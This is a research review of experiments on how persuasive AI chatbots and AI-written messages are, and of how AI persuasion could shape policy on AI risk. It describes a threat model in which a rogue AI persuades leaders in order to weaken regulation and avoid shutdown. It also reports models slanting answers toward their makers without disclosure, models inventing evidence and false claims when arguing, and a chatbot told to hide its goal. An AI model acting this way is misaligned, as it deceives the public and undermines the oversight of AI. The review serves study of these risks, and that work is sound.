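# Measured AI persuasion and its power to shape the public response to AI risk

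## The question and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. It mostly involves large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can write a fixed text or argue with people in conversation. Academics, AI companies and government institutes have tested both on tens of thousands of people, and political campaigns and foreign governments have tried AI-written content on real audiences. Much of the worry concerns elections and fraud. A narrower worry is that AI systems could influence how societies respond to the dangers of AI.

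Most hazards have no such influence. A flood does not affect the committee that sets the height of the levee, except through the damage it does, and no virus has ever talked a health minister out of a quarantine. The people who decide whether to regulate AI, on the other hand, may read briefings that an AI system wrote, and they answer to voters who put their questions to chatbots. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe the extreme case: a "rogue" AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and avoids shutdown. They argue that strong persuasive ability would help such a system push politics toward more data centres, less regulation of AI and more concentrated power. It could do this through public opinion, or through the few people at the top of a government or company, who direct everyone below them. Tadepalli (2026),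 in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the worry more simply: an AI that cannot yet do much in the world by itself could talk people into doing things for it. (He goes on to argue that persuasion of this strength has so far failed to show up outside experiments.)

Companies have tried to shape the public response to their own products before, as tobacco firms did by funding efforts to cast doubt on the evidence that smoking is harmful. An AI product can also make the argument itself, to each user in a separate, private conversation.

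### Who is doing the persuading

Three different actors could be behind the persuasion, and evidence about one does not always carry over to another.

One is an AI system with aims of its own, meaning only that its output tends steadily toward some result that nobody requested. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of ways such tendencies could do harm, includes "leadership manipulation" as a possible behavior, in which a model adapts its message to the listener's role and presents safety measures to decision-makers as needlessly restrictive. The entry does not report an actual incident. Researchers have measured milder slants, though none amounts to a plan to weaken regulation. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the user was considering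 investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering its rival OpenAI, and mostly did not mention that influence. The paper adds that models with pro-AI values could shift human attitudes in ways that reduce safety, though the biases it measured were often small. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that models tend to put AI at the top of the list when people ask for advice on investments, careers or courses of study.

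A developer could also steer what its chatbot says. It has money at stake in AI policy, and it controls the training and standing instructions of a product that may have hundreds of millions of users. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies', while models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such pattern. Asked whether an accusation of improper data harvesting was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, DeepSeek's model said no, an answer Finke and Casper singled out as unusually favourable. They could not tell whether developers had intended the slant, had caused it by accident, or had ended up with a model whose goals diverged from theirs.

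An outside group, such as a lobby, party or foreign government, can also rent or download a model and run its own campaign with it, openly or through sockpuppets (fake accounts posing as independent people).

Nearly all the evidence on how well AI persuades comes from systems that humans told to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, for instance, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. They chose the position the AI would argue for and wrote its instructions. Such an experiment is good evidence of a model's ability to persuade, no matter who decides that it should, because the reader sees the same words either way. But it provides no evidence about whether a model would start arguing unprompted.

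There is less research on models that were not instructed to persuade, and it is harder to interpret. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) found persuasion in virtually every everyday advice conversation it examined, but it counted ordinary appeals to logic and numbers, which make up much of advice. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), pushing a small open model's internal settings toward an "evil" or sycophantic persona did not significantly change how often it tried to persuade. In the voice conversations of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), opinions moved even when the model had no instruction to move them. Influence without intent seems fairly easy to find, but these studies contain no evidence of a model choosing to campaign on AI policy.

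### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion is the kind that works by giving people facts and reasons. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes these as reasons people can inspect and reject. Manipulation gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which deliberately causes a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. A chatbot arguing that licensing AI developers would bankrupt small firms is using rational persuasion if it relies on honest figures, but manipulation if it relies on an invented study.

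The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates persuasion from manipulation a little differently, by whether the person is fully aware of the influence. Under this test, stealth persuasion, in which a chatbot slips slanted arguments into ordinary use without telling the user, would be manipulation even if every fact in the answer were true. Overt persuasion, a conversation whose evident purpose is to argue for a position, would not count as manipulation. Evidence is mixed on whether hiding the purpose makes an argument more persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, warning people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used a chatbot speaking for a policy campaign, found that disclosure did reduce persuasion.

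Researchers disagree about the boundary between persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, concede that it is hard to apply in practice because many conversations mix the two. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) discusses whether the definition of manipulation should include harm at all. Changing the default on an organ donor form, for example, raises registrations through inertia, without giving people reasons, and many people would call the result good. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, defines harmful manipulation partly by whether it targets "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers".

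Experiments often measure honest and dishonest influence together, because a sound argument and a false statistic can move a survey answer in the same way. Akbulut and colleagues called their outcome "persuasive efficacy" for this reason, and counted manipulative tactics in the transcripts separately. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, roughly a fifth of the AI's checkable claims were inaccurate, so the measured effects also mix argument with error. This matters for AI policy because voters who turn against a bill after hearing good reasons are doing what voters in a democracy should do, but they get the same scores as voters swayed by fabricated evidence or a concealed sponsor.

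### Measuring a change of mind

In the standard experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to a persuasion group or a control group, and everyone rates the statement again afterwards. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. The persuasion may be a static message, such as an advert or article, or a conversation in which the AI replies to what the person says.

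Before-and-after change alone would mislead, because people's answers can change when they think harder about a question the second time or guess what the researcher hopes to see. This happens in the control group too, so subtracting its average answer from the treatment group's removes the effect. The first rating is still useful because adjusting for where each person started, as Hackenburg and colleagues do, makes the estimate more precise.

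The size of an effect depends on what the control group did, and this varied between studies. Control participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) chatted with an AI about something non-political, while those in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. Akbulut and colleagues used a tougher comparison: their control group read one-sided cards, so they measured what the AI adds to one-sided reading material. The choice of issue also affects the size of the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues picked issues with moderate public support for their first set of conversations, since someone who starts at 97 can hardly move up.

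Simon compares a ten-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. Many papers call these units "percentage points", which can mislead, because a shift of ten percentage points on an agreement scale does not mean that ten people in a hundred changed sides. The summary table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists shifts in belief in the same column as a rise in people's error rate on a task, all in percentage points. Other studies use different scales. *The AI's Poker Face* uses one from −5 to 5, where one unit corresponds to about ten points out of a hundred.

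For politics, the more useful measure is often the binary shift, the change in the share of people who support a policy when they must answer for or against. It depends heavily on how many people are near the midpoint. Suppose two towns of 100 people each rate their agreement with the statement "The government should license the most powerful AI systems," and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. An AI then argues against the statement, and everyone in both towns drops by exactly 6 points.

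| | Millbrook | Easton |
|---|---|---|
| People who start at 20 | 30 | 30 |
| People who start at 54 | 40 | 5 |
| People who start at 66 | 0 | 65 |
| People who start at 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Average before and after | 51.6 → 45.6 | 51.6 → 45.6 |
| Supporters before and after | 70 → 30 | 70 → 65 |
| Binary shift | −40 | −5 |

The averages in Millbrook and Easton match at both points in time, but licensing loses its majority in Millbrook and keeps it comfortably in Easton. The difference comes from the 40 people in Millbrook who began at 54 and ended at 48. They have not become committed opponents, and a 6-point push the other way would return them all to 54.

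Some studies report effects in standard deviations instead. The standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are, and dividing an effect by it lets readers compare studies that use different scales. In *Just the Facts*, for example, one version of the AI conversation lowered belief by 11.6 points, or 0.57 standard deviations, which implies a spread of about 20 points. The difference between the two towns doesn't show up in this unit. The 6-point drop is 0.26 standard deviations in Millbrook and 0.29 in Easton, so the effect looks slightly larger in Easton, even though the binary shift there was tiny.

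Akbulut and colleagues get closer to the binary question by counting "belief flips", which occur when a person crosses 50 toward the AI's side. They report the results as odds ratios, where a ratio of 2 means the odds of flipping were twice those in the control group. The same ratio can describe rare or common flips, so it does not show how many votes are at stake.

Persistence is the share of an effect that remains after days or weeks. If a conversation moves people 10 points and 4 points remain a month later, persistence is 40%. Researchers can compute it only for participants who return for a follow-up survey.

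A change in opinion also doesn't show that someone will act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with an AI changed both people's attitudes and whether they signed real petitions. The two effects were uncorrelated, so the conversations that changed opinion most were not reliably the ones that produced signatures. This matters because legislators hear from the constituents who act.

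### From a changed mind to a changed law

AI persuasion can alter AI policy only if six conditions hold. First, the system must be able to shift the opinions of people who pay attention, which controlled experiments test. Second, the system or whoever runs it must be willing to try. Audits of models that were not instructed to persuade provide evidence about the system, and records of past campaigns provide evidence about the people. Third, people in the target population must see the content and pay attention to it. Field studies and data from platforms and campaigns can show what share of them do. Fourth, the change in opinion must last until a vote or decision, which follow-up surveys can check. Fifth, counter-arguments must not cancel the change, which researchers can study by exposing people to both sides and by observing real contests. Sixth, the political system must respond, which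 depends largely on salience, the weight people give an issue when they vote or press politicians. Evidence on this last condition comes from political science and the history of lobbying.

Limited reach or a short-lived effect can greatly reduce how much a persuasive conversation shifts public opinion. If a conversation moves people 10 points but reaches only 5% of the public, and 40% of the effect lasts, the average lasting shift across the population is 0.2 points, before accounting for counterarguments. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, arguing that getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and that competing viewpoints could limit the impact of any one source. Participants in an experiment, by contrast,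 are paid to listen.

The most uncertain link depends on the actor. An outside group running a campaign is by definition willing to persuade people, but it has to attract an audience. A developer already has an audience, but people mostly use chatbots for things other than AI policy, and a company that slanted its answers would risk being caught. For a system pursuing its own aims, the largest unknown is whether it would be willing to persuade people.

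An AI system could also influence AI policy by persuading the few legislators, regulators, company leaders and advisers who set it directly. If some of them consulted the system every day, it would not need mass reach, and public salience would matter much less. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited their participants from an online panel of ordinary adults, and a shift in that group's views is weak evidence that AI could persuade a regulator with expert staff, a settled position and lobbyists on both sides.

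## Controlled experiments with persuasive chatbots

The best-studied part of the problem is whether a chatbot can change the minds of people who pay attention to it. Several large randomized experiments published since December 2025 have found that it can, often by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. The figures are easy to misread side by side, though, because some researchers compared the chatbot with a human persuader or with a second chatbot arguing the opposite case.

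### How far one conversation moves people

The largest set of experiments, by Hackenburg and colleagues, ran in the UK from December 2024 to May 2025. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each exchanged two to ten rounds of typed messages with a model. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. The experiments covered 707 issues and 19 models, from small downloadable ones that run on a laptop to the strongest commercial systems of the time. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with the control group. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5 points, and xAI's Grok-3 by about 9.

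Some participants read a 200-word static message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking to the model. The messages moved opinion by 6 to 7 points, and conversation added 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. The static messages therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Sample size may explain the disagreement, since reliably detecting a three-point gap requires a very large experiment.

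Opinions about presidential candidates are different because most voters have already heard a great deal about the candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned voters in three countries to a chatbot that supported one or the other of the two leading candidates, and measured the gap between the two groups on a 0 to 100 scale of candidate preference. That gap combines the effects of persuasion in both directions, so only roughly half of it is comparable with the results of Hackenburg and colleagues.

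Among 2,306 Americans, the gap between people who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot and people who talked to a pro-Trump one was 2.9 points. It was 10.0 points in Canada's 2025 federal election and 9.9 in Poland's presidential election the same year. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot also raised intentions to vote for Harris by 2.1 points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised intentions to vote for Trump by 1.4 points. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot rated themselves 2.4 points more likely to vote, and the pro-Trump chatbot had a similar effect on Trump supporters. In Canada, the chatbots had no significant overall effect on how likely supporters said they were to vote.

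The biggest shifts came on a far more obscure question, a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize and regulate psychedelic substances, which Lin and colleagues tested with about 500 people. Among the 193 who did not start with an extreme view, those who heard the case for voting yes ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who heard the case for voting no. Compared with a control group, even strong opponents moved 14.8 points toward supporting the measure, while strong supporters moved 5.6 points toward opposing it. Because there were only 99 strong opponents, their true average shift could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. The contrast with the presidential race is still large, most likely because most people had heard few arguments about psychedelics before talking to the chatbot.

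Much of the change wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* gives a similar figure for the election experiments, about a third after more than a month. The longest follow-up, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, covered 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations. The effect had fallen from 12.9 points on the day to 1.9. At that rate, a conversation in spring would still have an effect of about two points by an autumn vote. The remaining effect is some reassurance about the method, because people who had only told researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to keep doing so months later.

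### Chatbots against human persuaders and adverts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether chatbots change minds better than people do, in four experiments with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026. Three of the four concerned opinions on ten UK policy statements. Participants chatted by text with either a human or a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without being told which. The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard, because the tournament winners, canvassers and debaters in the table all competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

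| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | Chose the issues and researched them for about eight hours | 8.3 |
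| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Two further four-hour sessions studying the AI | 9.7 |

The AI beat every group, from the ordinary panel members (by 8.2 points) to the coached debaters (by 4.1). No individual human persuader had an estimated score above the AI's average. As coaching, the debaters could reread their old conversations, see how far each had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but a direct comparison of the two rounds showed a gain in persuasion of only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

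Of the participants who started out opposed to the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. This comes close to a binary shift from opposition to support, but the AI can't be credited with converting the full 48%, because people who start just below the midpoint sometimes cross it without being persuaded. The AI's 16.5-point lead over the humans is the safer figure.

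The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. This shows that the AI's advantage can extend beyond survey answers, but the stake was very small. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on the decision.

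The evidence comparing chatbots with adverts is thinner. In August 2025, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested four chatbots on 12,988 Americans, but it could compare them directly with an advert on only one issue: whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. On a binary measure, a video advert of 30 to 60 seconds shifted opinion by 13.5 points and the chatbots shifted it by an average of 20.3. On the second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page. The researchers instead reweighted a figure from an earlier experiment to fit the new sample, which gave 5.9 points for the advert, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

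That makes chatbots more persuasive per person, though they are probably less persuasive per minute, at least on the immigration question. In a typical conversation, participants had to read 614 words from the chatbot and type replies, while the advert lasted a minute at most. A campaign may find it much easier to get one minute of someone's attention than ten.

A second experiment in November 2025 tested newer models on 6,157 people, without an advert for comparison. The chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted views by an average of 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The uncertainty around these averages is considerable, but Claude also came first in the August experiment, where Grok also came last on average.

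AI's ability to persuade people in a single conversation seems to have grown much more slowly than its other abilities. In the contest with human experts, the 2026 models moved people by about 13 points, compared with 11.8 for GPT-4o a year earlier. The comparison is loose because the issues and instructions differed.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the possible causes of persuasiveness. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The researchers estimate that even a hundredfold increase would add only 3.2 points. The commercial models, however, showed no reliable trend, and two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because of post-training, the later stage in which a developer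 shapes how a model behaves.

The researchers also tried training models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations produced no detectable gain. For a second, more successful method, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a given reply would shift the other person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and used the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the open models' 7.3, but only 0.6 to the commercial models' 9.8. Llama-3.1-8B, a free model from Meta that is small enough for a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. An outside group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the best model or the permission of the company that makes it.

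Personalization made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive, despite years of concern about political microtargeting. Some chatbots received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalization added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points.

The instructions given to the model made more difference. The researchers compared eight sets of instructions. A bare request to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised that to 10.6. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the bare request: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. When the researchers combined the most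 effective model, training and instructions, they estimated an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start.

They attribute most of this to information density, the number of checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. Of the eight instructions, those that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, about 0.3 points per extra claim. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested, and 75% among commercial models. These correlations do not establish that information density causes the persuasion, because an instruction that produces more claims may also change other things about the conversation.

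The most informative test is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which also tried a version of the AI restricted to human speed and message length. The debaters typically took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. The restricted version lost the AI's entire advantage over the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants thought its arguments were weaker and said they had learned less, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

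The restriction reduced the number of words and slowed the pace as well as reducing the number of claims, so it does not isolate the effect of facts. But in a statistical model that included both words and claims, claims were the better predictor of persuasion. It is still unclear why they would matter. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might just take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Whatever the reason, a sockpuppet in a covert campaign has to pass for a human on social media and can't answer every comment instantly with 300 words of statistics, so it would probably lose most of the AI's advantage in each exchange, though thousands of them would still be cheap to run.

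Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts and evidence by forbidding some of their chatbots to use them. The gap between the two candidates' chatbots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In Poland they also removed personalization, which made no significant difference.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* disputes part of this account. It argues that a ban on facts may make a model worse at conversation generally, so the drop need not come from the missing facts. Its experiments used the same information instruction as Hackenburg and colleagues and found no overall benefit. With the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17.4 points to 20.3, but GPT-5 fell from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations that relied heavily on named sources and numbers did not change opinions more than others. Opinions changed most in conversations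 where the chatbot urged the person to do something, such as phone a state representative.

That last finding may reverse cause and effect, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest phoning a representative once the person has started to agree with it. A rating of how prominently a chatbot cites its sources also doesn't measure how many claims it makes. The number of claims remains the best-supported explanation for the AI's lead over human persuaders, but the GPT-5 result shows that telling a model to use more facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

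### The cost in accuracy

If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a chatbot trying to persuade will keep producing them, and their accuracy may suffer. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model also lowered accuracy slightly. In the most persuasive combinations, the AI made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or about seven, were false or misleading.

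It's less clear that the false claims contributed to persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its conversations became no more persuasive. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product. But the test was weak, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

People are poor at noticing when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims also contributed as much as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned something. Errors may also be unevenly distributed across the political spectrum. Nature Asia (2025), summarizing the election experiments, notes that chatbots supporting the right-wing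 candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can talk people into believing something false. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. A separate fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. The experiments had no control group, because earlier work with the same method had found almost no change in people who chatted about something unrelated. The reported effects are therefore changes from before to after the conversation.

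| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

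In most rows, the average shifts show no consistent advantage for the truth. (The researchers had explicitly allowed Claude, Grok and Gemini to invent evidence.) In the first experiment, though, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might be true, while arguing against it led a smaller number to reject it almost completely.

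Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left its ability to argue against them about the same. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it as it began to set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's.

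The remaining effect came largely from true statements. A chatbot can mention a suspicious coincidence and omit the dull explanation without saying anything false. Even in the quarter of standard GPT-4o conversations that scored highest for accuracy, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 11.5 points. Persuasion through true statements is probably the more relevant case for AI policy. Plenty of true facts support either side of a question like whether governments should license AI developers, so an accuracy rule would restrict a chatbot much less there than on a claim like a faked moon landing, which few true facts support.

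### Warnings, refusals and corrections

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of chatbots to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested whether this disclosure affects how persuasive chatbots are. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to GPT-5.6 Terra, which spoke for a campaign on one of 60 policy issues. Only the disclosure varied between groups. Opinions moved by 12.6 points in the group that saw no label, and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to keep its goal hidden. Opinions in that group moved by 6.3 points.

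The label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to one. Those who saw the instructions argued back more in their minds and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. The experiment had no control group without persuasion, so the halving is more trustworthy than the individual figures.

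Other experiments make it doubtful that knowing the purpose is enough by itself. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, yet it still produced gaps of about 10 points in Canada and Poland. The warning in *Just the Facts* also had no detectable effect. The order to hide the goal may explain the difference. People who read it learned that the campaign was being dishonest with them, which is worse than learning that it had an opinion. Because they saw everything on one card, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the order from that of the purpose.

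A disclosure like this also depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. A registered campaign might comply with a law requiring it, but a company quietly slanting its chatbot would have strong reason not to. If a model had developed a slant of its own, there might be nobody who knew what to disclose.

A model's own refusal is another kind of protection. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. With them, the model argued for conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations, the same as without them. OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in most of the rest, so belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

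GPT-5.2 resisted spreading falsehoods, but there is little sign that models resist political persuasion in general. In the November 2025 experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the chatbots almost always followed their instructions, though in one conversation Claude declined to argue for a side and discussed both instead. A model that won't argue for a flat Earth may still argue against an AI safety bill, and someone running an open model can remove its safeguards.

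Correcting the false claims afterwards worked well. After participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory gave their final ratings, Costello and colleagues told them that the AI had misled them, and a second chatbot went through the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. But the conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came immediately, addressed exactly what the person had just read, and came from the people who had arranged the deception and now admitted it. In public life, a rebuttal usually comes late and from a rival, and many people who heard the original claim never see it.

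People were also more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 points. Arguing for a theory raised it by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant, even though both models had moved private belief by more than 20 points. Perhaps people worry about looking foolish, in which case they would be less cautious about AI policy, where neither side is especially embarrassing to repeat.

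### What the experiments leave out

All these studies paid their participants. Hackenburg and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed a short writing test and required at least two rounds of conversation. Participants could stop after that but averaged seven rounds, which suggests that many found the discussion interesting enough to continue. But they had already set the time aside, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to sit through a long, fact-heavy political argument outside a survey.

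The topics tended to be ones on which opinions are easier to change. The disclosure experiment used 60 issues that had already shown strong effects, and the conspiracy experiments used theories that participants were unsure about. The average effects in these experiments therefore provide little evidence about people with firm views.

Participants also usually heard only one side. Lin and colleagues sent opposing chatbots to different people, so the 22.7-point gap on psychedelics is between two groups that each heard one case. If both chatbots had reached every voter, individuals might still have changed their minds, but overall support might hardly have moved. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments came closest to a reply, and they more than cancelled the original effect. In a real fight over an AI bill, companies, campaigners, journalists and possibly several chatbots would all be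 talking to the same voters.

Most of the measured effects also come from one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas many people now use the same chatbot every day. Repeated use could make the effects build up, or people could learn to discount what the chatbot tells them. Costello and colleagues' results hint at both possibilities, since people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade and people who used it often were harder to persuade.

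## Large-scale studies of AI-written political messages

A chatbot can persuade only people who agree to talk to it. A static message, such as a post, leaflet, email or opinion article, takes much less effort from the reader, and a campaign can send the same text to a million people. Static messages are therefore the cheapest way AI could flood a policy debate. Experiments on AI-written messages go back to at least 2021, so some of the best-known results come from models that are now obsolete.

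### AI writers and human writers

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans, run in November and December 2022, around the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote short messages in favour of policies such as a carbon tax. Ordinary people also wrote messages for two of the policies, with a $100 bonus offered for the most persuasive. On a ban on smoking in public places, the AI messages moved readers by 3.6 points and the human messages by 3.4. On an assault weapons ban, the figures were 1.8 and 2.4. Neither difference between the AI and human messages was statistically significant.

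About 94% of the people who read an AI message about assault weapons thought a human had written it. Readers still found the AI messages better informed, more logical and less angry than the human ones, which seemed to contain more stories.

These results are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but they show that AI matched ordinary writers four years ago. Professional campaigners might have done better than the amateurs in the experiment.

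Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled this work with six other studies that compared AI and human persuaders, for a total of 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.4 points if people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. The estimate is compatible with a small advantage for either AI or humans. It measures only the difference between the two, so AI messages may still have persuaded readers.

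The studies' results varied by much more than chance would explain, probably because they tested different things. Seven of the twelve comparisons used static messages and five used conversations. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the topics ranged from vaccines to quiz questions. Some studies measured support for a policy, while others measured only how effective a message seemed. In a combined analysis, differences in model, format and topic accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. The same analysis found that AI did better against humans in conversations than in static messages.

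That explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because an analysis with so many factors and only twelve results can fit almost any set of results. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant effect when they examined each factor alone, and in their combined analysis GPT-3 models came out as more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. Their search also ended in May 2025, before the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters in conversation.

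*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) is the newest large test of static text. In it, 7,996 people in the UK read short political paragraphs. The paragraphs came from an earlier stage, in which people wrote their own opinions and then received an AI version they could edit. The AI versions moved readers 1.4 points more than the human ones.

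The AI version led by 2.9 points where it had most changed readers' impressions of the author, and had no detectable lead where it had changed them little. AI changed those impressions most when the person's own writing was weak, so part of the 2.9-point lead may reflect poor human paragraphs.

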